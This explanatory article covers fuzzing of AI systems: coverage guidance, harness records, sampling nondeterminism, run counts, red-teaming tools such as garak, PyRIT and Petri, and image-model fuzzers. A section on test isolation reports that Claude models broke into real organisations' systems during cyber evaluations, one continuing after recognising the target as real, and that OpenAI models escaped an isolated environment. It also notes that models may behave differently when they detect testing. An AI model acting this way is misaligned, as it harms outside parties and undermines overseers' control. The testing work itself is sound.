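# Fuzzing AI systems: generating, storing and reusing failure inputs, and measuring test coverage

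## How fuzzing works and what changes when the target is a trained model

Fuzzing tests software automatically. A program called a fuzzer generates or alters inputs, runs the system under test on each one and keeps those that make it fail. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, in which Barton Miller's team crashed 25 to 33 percent of the Unix command-line tools it tested by feeding them random characters. *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), from the Polish computer emergency response team CERT Polska, still counts fuzzing among the most effective ways to find vulnerabilities, but says each run needs many hours of preparation.

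Since about 2018, researchers have also fuzzed machine-learning systems: image classifiers, language models, and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. The same basic loop works on these targets, but researchers have had to build new signals to steer the search and new checks to recognise failures, because the existing ones mostly don't carry over.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the inputs the program expects. For example, a library that decodes PNG images rejects random bytes at once, while a valid PNG file mostly exercises code that the developers have already tried. The useful inputs are close enough to a valid PNG file to pass the first checks but malformed enough to cause a failure in later code.

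A fuzzer for the same library starts from a seed corpus, here a few small PNG files, and adds new inputs to it. The mutator turns an existing input into a new one, for instance by flipping a bit in the file's header. A library cannot run by itself, so the tester writes a harness, the code that connects the fuzzer to its target. The harness formats each input, runs the target and records the outputs and settings. The documentation of Fuchsia, a Google operating system, similarly distinguishes the engine that produces inputs from the function that passes them to a particular interface.

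The oracle decides whether the result of a run is a failure. It can be a rule, a program, another model or a person. An input on which the system violates a stated property is a counterexample, or failure input; for the PNG library, the property might be that no file makes it crash. Coverage measures how much of the target the inputs have exercised so far, which in ordinary software usually means how much of the code has run. Usage varies a little between projects. The *Glossary* for ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers on many machines, mostly uses "corpus" more narrowly, to mean a set of minimal inputs that together reach as much code as possible.

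### The loop in AFL

AFL, short for american fuzzy lop, is the fuzzer that many later ones extend or measure themselves against. Michal Zalewski released it in 2013 while working at Google, and volunteers now maintain a successor, AFL++. Before a run, the tester compiles the target with a special compiler that inserts a few extra instructions wherever the program can branch. These instructions record the route that the program takes through its own code. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, the program's manual, then gives the loop in six steps, which come down to this:

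1. Load the seed files into a queue.
2. Take the next file from the queue.
3. Trim it as far as possible without changing the program's measured behaviour.
4. Mutate it many times over, running the program on each result.
5. Add a mutated file to the queue if it made the program move between two blocks of code in a way that no earlier file had.
6. Return to step 2.

The fuzzer saves files that crash the program, or make it hang past a time limit, in separate folders for a person to inspect. The manual recommends small seed files that differ in function, since fifty holiday photographs are no better than one for testing an image library.

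The mutations are crude and require no knowledge of the file format. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin, describes a first stage that works through the file in order, flipping bits, adding or subtracting numbers from 1 to 35, and writing in values that programmers often mishandle, such as −1 or the largest integer that fits. Later stages apply several random changes together, delete and duplicate chunks, and join pieces of two files.

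Step 5 makes up for the crudeness. AFL records pairs of consecutive code blocks. Suppose one input takes the program through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and a second takes it through A, B, C, A and E. The second run contains two new pairs, C to A and A to E, so AFL keeps that input. A third input loops through A, B and C three times before going on to D and E. This path is very different, but every pair in it has occurred before, so AFL would discard the input if it only checked for new pairs. AFL also counts how often each pair occurs in a run, in coarse bands (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), and it keeps the third input because A to B now occurs three times. If a loop goes from 47 passes to 48, the count stays in the same band and AFL doesn't treat it as new.

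AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old design document for the original AFL, reports how much this feedback helped in fuzzing GNU patch, which applies lists of changes to text files. Each fuzzing strategy started from the same dummy text file.

| What guided the fuzzer | Branch transitions reached |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting file alone) | 163 |
| Nothing (blind mutation, comparable number of runs) | 265 |
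| New code blocks | 1,130 |
| New transitions between blocks | 2,070 |
| New transitions and their counts (AFL) | 2,597 |

This result comes from one program and one pass through the queue, but the gap is large. The same document has much less evidence on failures. In a second trial, which began with a valid patch file and left out the random mutations, AFL reached 2,040 transitions and found one crash, while blind mutation reached 1,409 and found none. Reaching more code gives a fuzzer more chances to hit a bug, but coverage doesn't measure how many bugs it finds.

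A week without new bugs is also weak evidence that a program is sound. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) followed campaigns on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and found that bugs often arrive in bursts with slow stretches between them. Better fuzzers don't keep reaching further, either. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 CPU-hours to measure AFL++'s progress over the years and found that its exploration of new program behaviour had plateaued.

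Manès and colleagues classify AFL as a grey-box fuzzer because it collects a little information from inside the target. A black-box fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals to find inputs that would lead down a given path, which takes much more computation per input. With AI systems, the choice often depends on access. A tester who reaches a language model through a company's web service may see only its text, whereas someone who has the model's files can read every intermediate number.

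### Three differences with a trained model

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from its weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted to fit data. The usual kind is a neural network, a series of layers that each multiply their input by weights and apply a simple function to the result. Photographs of a cat and a lorry go through practically the same instructions in the same order, and only the values being computed differ.

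Code coverage is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly a set of inputs has tested a network. Under AFL's rule, the first image would cover almost every transition, so hardly any later image would count as new and the fuzzer would be mutating inputs almost blindly. A language model repeats the same computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a longer text does little more than raise the transition counts. Code coverage remains informative for the software around the network, which decodes image files, splits text into tokens or calls an agent's tools, because that software branches like any other program. For the network itself, researchers have looked for novelty in the values it computes. One such measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Fuzzers such as TensorFuzz keep inputs that produce unfamiliar internal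 values. AFL's results on GNU patch are not evidence that these substitutes lead to failures, so separate experiments are needed to test that.

The operating system reports a crash, but when a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign or a language model gives dangerous instructions, the program finishes normally. Its exit status is the same as after a correct run, so the oracle has to judge the content of the output.

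Ordinary fuzzing can detect some wrong outputs as well as crashes. Zalewski recommends making a program abort deliberately when two libraries for large-number arithmetic give different results for the same input, or when compressing and then decompressing a file fails to restore it. The arithmetic check is a differential test, which runs one input on two comparable systems and treats different results as a possible failure. The compression check uses one system and a relation that must hold for every file. Both methods can be applied to models, but the results are less certain. If two libraries return different products for the same multiplication, at least one is wrong, but two language models can phrase the same correct answer differently. They can also make the same mistake, which comparing their answers would not reveal.

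Judging the content of a model's output also limits which inputs are worth generating. A corrupt file is a fair test for a decoder, which ought to reject it cleanly, but random pixels are a dubious test for a classifier that must choose between cats and lorries, because neither label would be right. So a mutator for models usually has to keep enough of the input's meaning that a right answer still exists, for example by dimming a photograph or rewording a question. The model's developers would expect it to handle many of the resulting inputs, so such inputs do not fit well with a definition of fuzzing as testing with unexpected inputs.

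Outputs may also vary from run to run. A language model normally picks each token at random from a computed probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on some runs and a refusal on others. If a prompt fails 2 percent of the time, a single run will almost certainly miss the failure, and even fifty independent runs have only about a 64 percent chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Conventional fuzzing has a milder form of this problem. When a tester cannot reproduce a crash that AFL found, the most likely cause, according to the AFL manual, is a mismatched memory limit, and correcting the setting solves it. A language model's output can vary in normal operation, sometimes even with random sampling turned off, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

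A counterexample for such a model is therefore an input together with its failure rate under recorded settings. Estimating that rate takes repeated runs, which are slow for large models. AFL can start hundreds of processes a second on a small program, while a large language model may need several seconds for one answer. Each repeat takes time the fuzzer could have used to try another input.

### Benchmarks, adversarial attacks and mutation testing

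A benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of inputs, usually with known answers, so its scores can be compared across systems. A fuzzer generates inputs as it runs, often in response to the target's behaviour, and is designed to return to regions where it has found something interesting. If 900 out of 10,000 generated inputs fail, that therefore does not mean that 9 percent of users' requests would fail, or that a system with 600 failures in its own run is safer.

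Adversarial attacks are closer to fuzzing. In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker takes one picture and calculates which tiny change to its pixels will push the classifier furthest towards a wrong label. The attack ends once that picture fools the model, whereas a fuzzer maintains a collection of inputs, chooses among them, and continues after finding its first failure. The two are easy to combine because an attack can serve as the fuzzer's mutator.

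A fuzzer mutates inputs to find faults in a program as it stands, whereas mutation testing alters the program to measure how well existing tests detect faults. For example, changing "a and b" to "a or b" in a condition creates a faulty version, called a mutant. A test in which a is true and b is false detects this change if it checks the result. The tests' score is the share of mutants they detect.

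### Which parts of AI systems researchers have fuzzed

A survey released as a preprint in August 2026, without peer review, gives the broadest count so far of studies that fuzz AI systems. It covers work from January 2015 to February 2026 and includes only studies with a recognisable loop of generating inputs, running the target, monitoring it and reporting failures. It excludes attacks that only optimise an input and papers that use AI to fuzz ordinary software. A search of five scholarly databases returned 3,905 records, of which 45 passed the first screening. Following citations backwards and forwards from those 45 added 167 more, and 125 studies remained after further checks.

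Of these, 59 test trained models, 38 test the frameworks and libraries that models run on, 14 test compilers or backends (the software that translates a model into instructions for particular hardware), and 13 test whole systems such as self-driving software. One study tests both a model and a whole system. The number of studies per year rose from 4 in 2018 to 29 in 2025.

Of the 125 studies, 52, or about two-fifths, test frameworks, libraries, compilers and backends, which are largely conventional software. Code coverage is still a meaningful measure for these targets, and a crash is still a failure. The total therefore overstates how much research has dealt with the harder case of a model that runs normally but gives a bad answer. The reported failures also suggest this, since 49 studies report misclassification, while 33 report crashes or runtime errors and 29 report numerical inconsistencies,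 with some studies in more than one group.

The survey's exact counts are uncertain. Most of the candidate papers came from citation trails rather than the keyword search, a sign that the field has little shared vocabulary, so other relevant papers may well be missing. Two language models proposed the classifications, which one person then corrected and another checked; those two people initially agreed on 144 of 208 papers, or 69 percent. The survey is also inconsistent about what counts as part of the field. It describes DeepXplore, a 2017 system that looks for disagreements between neural networks, as an example of fuzzing a model, but its final collection contains nothing from before 2018.

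## The test harness: sending inputs to a model and recording the results

A fuzzer sends inputs to its target through a harness. The harness for an image decoder only has to supply a file, but one for a language model usually has to supply the input along with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), settings that control the random choice of tokens, the conversation so far and, if the model is an agent, tools to call. Any of these can change whether an input causes a failure. If the harness sets one wrongly, the tester may see failures that users never would, or miss failures that users will see. If the harness doesn't record them, it may be impossible to reproduce a failure.

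### From input to output

Suppose a fuzzer is testing a shop's customer-service agent, which can look up orders and issue refunds but must never refund the same order twice. The mutator has just reworded a customer's complaint.

The harness first checks that the new message is a fair test. It might reject a message that is too long for the model or too garbled to ask for anything. Petri, an open tool in which one language model questions another, has an optional filter, for example, that scores the questioning model's messages for realism. The minimum score is 0.6 unless the tester changes it, according to the tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

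An adapter then converts the message to the format the model accepts, which differs between providers. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has adapters for over 20 providers and for models that testers run themselves, according to UK AISI's guide.

The request also limits the length of the answer, and this limit alone can determine the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 mathematics problems under different limits. The model scored 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55 percent with 256 and 93.18 percent with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59.2 percent of the answers. A fuzzer with that setting would report hundreds of unfinished answers as wrong. A test for dangerous instructions could instead miss a failure, because the answer might stop before it reached the dangerous part.

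Many model services keep nothing between requests, so the harness stores the conversation and resends all of it with each new message. According to Microsoft's documentation, PyRIT, the company's tool for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, has a memory component that its other parts can use to look up earlier messages. Petri can roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message. A harness that does this must also record the abandoned branch, since the failure may be in it.

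When the agent tries to issue a refund, the harness should call a stub, a stand-in that returns a plausible response without moving real money. Stubs can cause false failures. If the stub doesn't record the first refund, the agent may look up the order, find no refund and reasonably issue another. The harness will then report a violation that the real system would have prevented. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation harnesses, found that 28.1 percent of them support interactive agents, so most don't support this sort of test.

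Because each answer takes seconds, the harness sends many requests at once. A provider may reject some of them for exceeding its rate limit, and the harness has to retry these without counting them as refusals by the model. It also needs a spending limit, since an agent stuck in a loop can keep making paid requests. UK AISI's reference pages for Inspect list separate limits on messages, tokens, turns, time and cost. The harness should record a run that hits one of these limits as stopped, not as passed.

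### What each record must hold

To repeat a run, a tester needs at least the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model name or weights revision, and the date | A provider may later use the same name for a different model |
| Serving software, its version, numerical precision and hardware, where known | The same weights can produce different text on different software |
| Full system prompt and prompt template | A change of wording can change the answer |
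| Temperature, other sampling settings, length limit and random seed, including default values | Defaults change between versions |
| Every message, tool call and tool response, in order | An agent's next step depends on all of them |
| Harness version and the exact command | The harness formats the input and reads the output |
| Output, reason for stopping, errors and retries | An unfinished answer needs different treatment from a finished one |
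| The oracle's version, with the prompt and settings of any model that acts as judge | A different judge may reach a different verdict |

The run date matters because some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) therefore gives the exact model name and the range of run dates for each configuration it tested. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a tool for evaluations with model judges. The tool's record format includes the settings actually used and a hash of each judge prompt, which is a short code that changes whenever the prompt does. The old prompt can't be recovered from its hash, so the record needs the text as well.

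A test run can depend on more than one random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) reports an audit of 17 launches of an agent benchmark in which nobody had recorded the seed for Python's hash function. The simulated environment used that function to order some of its results and to seed its own random numbers, so fixing the model server's seed did not guarantee the same sequence of tool calls.

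Testers can't always control a model's settings. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by agents, the hosted services exposed neither temperature nor seed. Others can use saved transcripts to check the analysis, but not to make the model produce the same decisions again.

Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, with the input, output and score of each test case. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that by default Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. This saves space, but a fuzzer's only failure may come at call 5,000, so full logging is better for fuzzing. Inspect also saves the provider's identifier for each request, if there is one, and keeps the original score when someone corrects it.

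The harness can also have bugs. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for truncated logs that the software had read as empty. A tester relying on such a log could have concluded that the run contained no failures.

### Why the same input can pass and fail

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The sampling software converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. At a temperature setting of T, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens, where z is the score. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73 percent chance at T = 1 and an 88 percent chance at T = 0.5. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random.

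Answers can still vary at temperature zero, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order depends mainly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can change because other people are using the service. Another common explanation for the changing order is that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this as the main cause, since the same multiplication on the same chip gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

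These tiny rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. The lab asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After a split, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers can drift further apart.

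When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a slowdown of about 34 percent for its own version. Testers who run the model themselves can accept the slowdown to get repeatable answers, but *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that hosted services don't guarantee them.

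A model's output can vary between runs without changing the test verdict. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment at temperature zero, and every version was correct. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 shifted significantly. Verdicts are therefore probably most likely to change between runs on inputs where the model is nearly undecided, for example between refusing and complying. A fuzzer that searches for failures will tend to find many such inputs.

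Small differences accumulate over an agent's many steps. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding evaluation five times with the same model and settings. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, 1 failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Yet the overall quality score barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. A steady average is therefore poor evidence that any particular input will give the same result again.

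Some testers set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation, but that can hide failures. If, at the temperature users get, the first token of a refusal has a 70 percent chance and the first token of a harmful answer has a 30 percent chance, a run at temperature zero will almost always show the refusal. *GYROval* reports a related warning from Evan Miller that evaluating at zero may bias the estimate, or merely move the variation from repeats of a question to differences between questions. The deployed temperature is better for estimating what users will see. *M-GATE* (2026) also notes that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

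### How many runs an input needs

If an input fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, this has to be 0.05 or less. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For an input that fails 1 percent of the time, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 runs.

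| Failure rate per run | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a small failure rate p, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If 299 runs produce no failures, they rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A 1 percent rate may still be a concern, because someone who sends such a prompt 100 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing it fail at least once.

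Seeing one failure doesn't establish the failure rate either. One failure in 299 runs is compatible, at the same level of confidence, with true rates from about 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 50. A tester also shouldn't dismiss a failure that doesn't repeat immediately, because an input that fails 1 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of passing all of its next ten runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the harness or the provider returns a stored answer for a repeated prompt, 299 runs provide only one observation. At temperature zero, most of the answers may be identical, so the runs provide little more than one observation.

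Running each of 10,000 inputs 299 times would take almost three million runs, so a fuzzer has to divide its runs between new inputs and repeats. If 299 different inputs each fail 1 percent of the time, running each of them once gives the same 95 percent chance of seeing a failure as running one of them 299 times. A sensible plan is to run many inputs once and repeat those that fail or come close. Repeats show how reliable the model is on one input, but not on inputs the fuzzer hasn't tried. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly treats an evaluation as two draws, first of a task and then of an attempt at it.

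*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results from running Claude Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 78 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same task accounted for the rest. Adding tasks therefore gave a more precise estimate of the average score than adding repeats. However, of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 in all five runs, and a single run could not have shown which 12 those were.

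Comparing two systems requires running the whole test set repeatedly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 500 programming tasks. According to its power analysis, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

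### Four open tools

garak, PyRIT, Inspect and Petri divide the work in similar ways but use different words for the parts.

| | garak | PyRIT | Inspect | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Probe | Dataset, attack and converters | Dataset and solver | Seed instruction and auditor |
| System under test | Generator | Target | Model | Target |
| Oracle | Detector | Scorer | Scorer | Judge |
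| Record | Report | Memory (a database) | Log | Inspect log |
| Do inputs change with feedback? | In some probes | In multi-turn attacks | Only if the tester's solver does this | Yes, within a conversation |

Two of these terms are easy to misread. In garak, a "generator" is the model that generates answers, whereas in fuzzing a generator usually produces the inputs. In Inspect, the "target" of a test case is the expected answer, not the system under test.

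garak scans a language model for known kinds of weakness, such as leaking data or giving in to prompts designed to get round its safety training. In the default mode that garak's reference guide describes, the harness goes through the chosen probes one by one and runs the detectors that each probe names. Optional parts called buffs alter the probes' prompts, much as a mutator would. The garak project page describes a combination of static, dynamic and adaptive probes, so whether a scan replays a fixed list depends on which probes the tester selects.

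PyRIT has separate parts that testers can swap. A converter changes a prompt, for instance by rephrasing it or putting the text into an image, and testers can chain several converters. A scorer returns its result to the attack. A single-turn attack tries to reach its goal with one message, while a multi-turn attack can use the target's replies to choose what to send next.

Inspect is a general framework for evaluations. It sends the same inputs every time when used with a fixed dataset and a simple solver (the part that carries out each test case), and its "epochs" setting repeats them. Testers can also build adaptive methods on top of it, such as Petri. Petri starts from a seed, which is a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model uses the seed to invent a user and write a system prompt for the target model. It then chooses each message based on the target's last answer,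 for up to 30 turns by default. Afterward, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool and reported a trial of 111 seeds on 14 models. The current version has more than 170 seeds, and Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An add-on called Dish runs the target model with its real system prompt and surrounding software, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

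Fixed lists of inputs, such as benchmarks, are good for comparing systems, but an adaptive tool can find failures that no list contains. Petri adapts more narrowly than AFL, which adds useful files to its queue. Petri's auditor responds within a conversation, but the standard workflow doesn't add successful messages to the seeds for later audits, so testers who want this have to build that step themselves.

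### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent under test can run commands and open network connections, so the harness also has to prevent it from affecting anything outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its own models had hacked another company during testing.

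In the exercises, the models had to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, the machines did have internet access. The models found real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against misuse, which is normal in capability tests but safe only if the environment is closed.

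Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The open connection and the false statement in the prompt support that view, but they don't explain everything the models did. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and then reasoned that it wasn't, and Anthropic concedes that the model's behaviour fell short. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is also judging its own conduct, and when it disclosed the incidents it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an evaluation organisation.

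The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months before anyone looked for it. Anthropic says it might have helped to check every route to the internet before testing, watch the logs during runs and state in the prompt which systems were in scope. The problem appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so a trial of 300 runs would have had little more than a 1 percent chance of showing it. Checking the routes doesn't depend on the model, so a single attempt to connect to an outside address from inside the test machine could have shown the problem.

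An open connection is easier to prevent than an escape through a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting such a vulnerability, and a connection check beforehand might not have revealed it. Anthropic argues that test environments for agents this skilled need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run, even if the environments contain only fictional data.

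## Generating failure inputs for image models

Most early work on fuzzing trained models tested image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Many of the experiments used MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A picture is a grid of numbers, so a mutator can change it by any amount, and the classifier will return a class for any grid of the right size. However, the altered picture may no longer show what the original showed.

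DeepXplore, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, three tools from 2017 to 2019, introduced most of the basic methods. They are now of historical interest, and their best-documented results come from networks that are tiny by present standards. TensorFuzz most closely resembles AFL.

### TensorFuzz

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) applies AFL's fuzzing loop to a neural network. After each run, the fuzzer reads two sets of numbers from the network, one to decide whether the network's behaviour was new and the other to decide whether the run was a failure.

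The fuzzer favours recent additions when it picks an image. At time t, the probability of choosing image c_k, which joined the corpus at time t_k, is

p(c_k, t) = exp(t_k − t) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ − t).

An image added one time unit later than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. If one image arrives per time unit, the newest gets about 63 percent of the picks, the one before it 23 percent and the one before that 9 percent. Odena and Goodfellow reasoned that recent additions are more likely to lead to something new, and that this advantage fades with time. But exp(−t) cancels out of the formula, so an image loses its advantage only when newer ones arrive. Picking uniformly at random also worked acceptably, but they found the weighted rule faster.

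The mutator adds random noise to every pixel, then clips the result to the range of pixel values in the training data. The tester sets the strength of the noise and can also limit how much each pixel can differ from its value in the original seed image (an L∞ norm constraint). Because this limit is always measured from the seed image, repeated mutations can't exceed it.

The tester defines a failure with an objective function, which checks the chosen outputs for a particular state, such as an invalid number or a disagreement between two networks. The function only needs to return true or false.

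Deciding what counts as new was harder. Odena and Goodfellow considered neuron coverage too easy to exhaust with a few images. Treating every new set of internal values as new behaviour would be no better, since almost every image would qualify. They settled on distance. The fuzzer stores the activations (the values that the network's neurons compute) for each image in the corpus, and keeps a new image x only if

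min over stored images c of ‖a(x) − a(c)‖ > L,

where a(x) is the list of activations for x, the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance, and L is a number that the tester chooses. If L is too small, the corpus fills with near-duplicates, and if it is too large, the fuzzer throws away useful intermediate steps. An approximate search for the nearest stored neighbour keeps the check fast. The tester also chooses which activations to compare. The logits, which are the network's final scores before it turns them into probabilities, or the layer just before them, were often enough.

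In their first experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier to 98 percent accuracy with a deliberately badly written loss function, the formula that measures a network's error. For some inputs, this function could produce a non-finite value, such as the "not a number" code that a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. No image in MNIST triggered this fault. TensorFuzz found an input that did in all 10 runs, while random search found none in 10 trials of 100,000 samples each. If those million samples were independent, the rate at which random samples trigger the fault is below about 3 in a million.

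The novelty rule probably helped because this sort of fault tends to appear at extreme values. For example, a common mistake in a loss function is to take the logarithm of a probability that has been rounded to zero. TensorFuzz keeps images with unusual final scores and builds on them, which can bring it closer to such extremes. The result is good evidence that guidance can reach a rare numerical fault, but it comes from one small network with a fault that its developers had put there. The version published a year later, *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019), partly answers this objection by reporting broken loss functions in popular GitHub projects.

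The second experiment compared a digit classifier with a compressed copy. Developers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits to run it more efficiently. Odena and Goodfellow cut theirs from 32 bits per number to 16, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The fuzzer then searched near the test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found disagreements for about 70 percent of the test images tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements.

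From the test set alone, compression would have appeared to change nothing. But a limit of 0.4 is not very tight, since it lets a black pixel become mid-grey on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all images this close to a seed still clearly belong to one class, but they don't report having human raters check this.

The last experiment in the TensorFuzz paper was an early attempt at fuzzing a language model. The target was a small network, trained on Shakespeare, that wrote text one character at a time. The mutator deleted, added or replaced single characters in the opening text, and the fuzzer measured novelty from the network's internal state after it read that text. A failure was either repeating a word too many times in a row or producing any of ten forbidden words. In a single 24-hour run of each method, both TensorFuzz and random search found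 repetitions, but TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of the forbidden words and random search only one. The fuzzer reset the model's random seed before every sample, so each failure depended on one particular seed as well as the input, and the same input might rarely cause that failure with other seeds.

### DeepXplore's search by gradient

A year before TensorFuzz, *DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and three colleagues, took a more direct approach. A neural network is a chain of differentiable functions, so a tester with access to its weights can calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower any chosen output. DeepXplore changes the image slightly in the direction that increases its objective, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

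The tool needs at least two networks that do the same task, and it looks for an image that they classify differently. In the notation of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the part of the objective that produces disagreement is

Σ over k ≠ j of f_c^k(x) − λ₁ f_c^j(x),

where f_c^k(x) is network k's confidence that image x belongs to class c. Raising this value keeps the other networks confident in class c while network j loses confidence in it. DeepXplore adds the activation of one neuron that is still inactive, multiplied by a second weight, λ₂. It picks a new neuron at random at each step, so the search raises neuron coverage as it looks for disagreements. Users can supply constraints so that the changes stay plausible for the task, for example by lightening or darkening the whole picture or by confining the changes to a small patch.

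A gradient gives each step a direction, whereas TensorFuzz tries random noise and keeps what looks new. But gradient search needs a smooth objective, which some failures don't have. Odena and Goodfellow point out that there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number", so there was no obvious way to use a gradient to find the fault they had planted. They could still search for it because their objective function only had to detect the failure when it occurred.

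DeepXplore's need for several comparable networks is also a practical obstacle. A company may have only one model for a task, and training another just to test the first is expensive. A later tool, DLFuzz, compares one network's answers before and after a barely visible change to the image. This requires only one model, but it assumes that the change doesn't alter the correct answer.

### DeepHunter's transformations and scheduling

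*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) kept the coverage-guided loop but changed the mutator and the rule for picking seeds. It argued that random mutations often produce images that people can't recognise, so it used eight familiar edits instead. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four change the geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation).

DeepHunter can apply pixel edits repeatedly but allows at most one geometric edit, because its developers found that several in a row tend to ruin the image. Every starting image is one that the network classifies correctly. If the network gives the altered version a different class, DeepHunter counts an error and sets the image aside. If the class stays the same and the image increases coverage, DeepHunter queues it for further mutation. After updating the model, a tester can also rerun the images that pass.

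The other change was to how the fuzzer chooses the next image to mutate. DeepHunter's main rule lowers an image's chance of selection each time the fuzzer uses it. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues compared this rule with others on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier. They started from 500 images and ran the fuzzer for 2,000 iterations, which took about eight minutes at their average speed. DeepTest, in the table, is a 2018 tool for testing driving networks.

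| How the fuzzer picked the next image | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Less often the more it had used the image | 2,096 |
| Uniformly at random | 2,030 |
| TensorFuzz's preference for recent images | 680 |
| DeepTest's preference for recent images | 677 |
| No coverage guidance | 390 |

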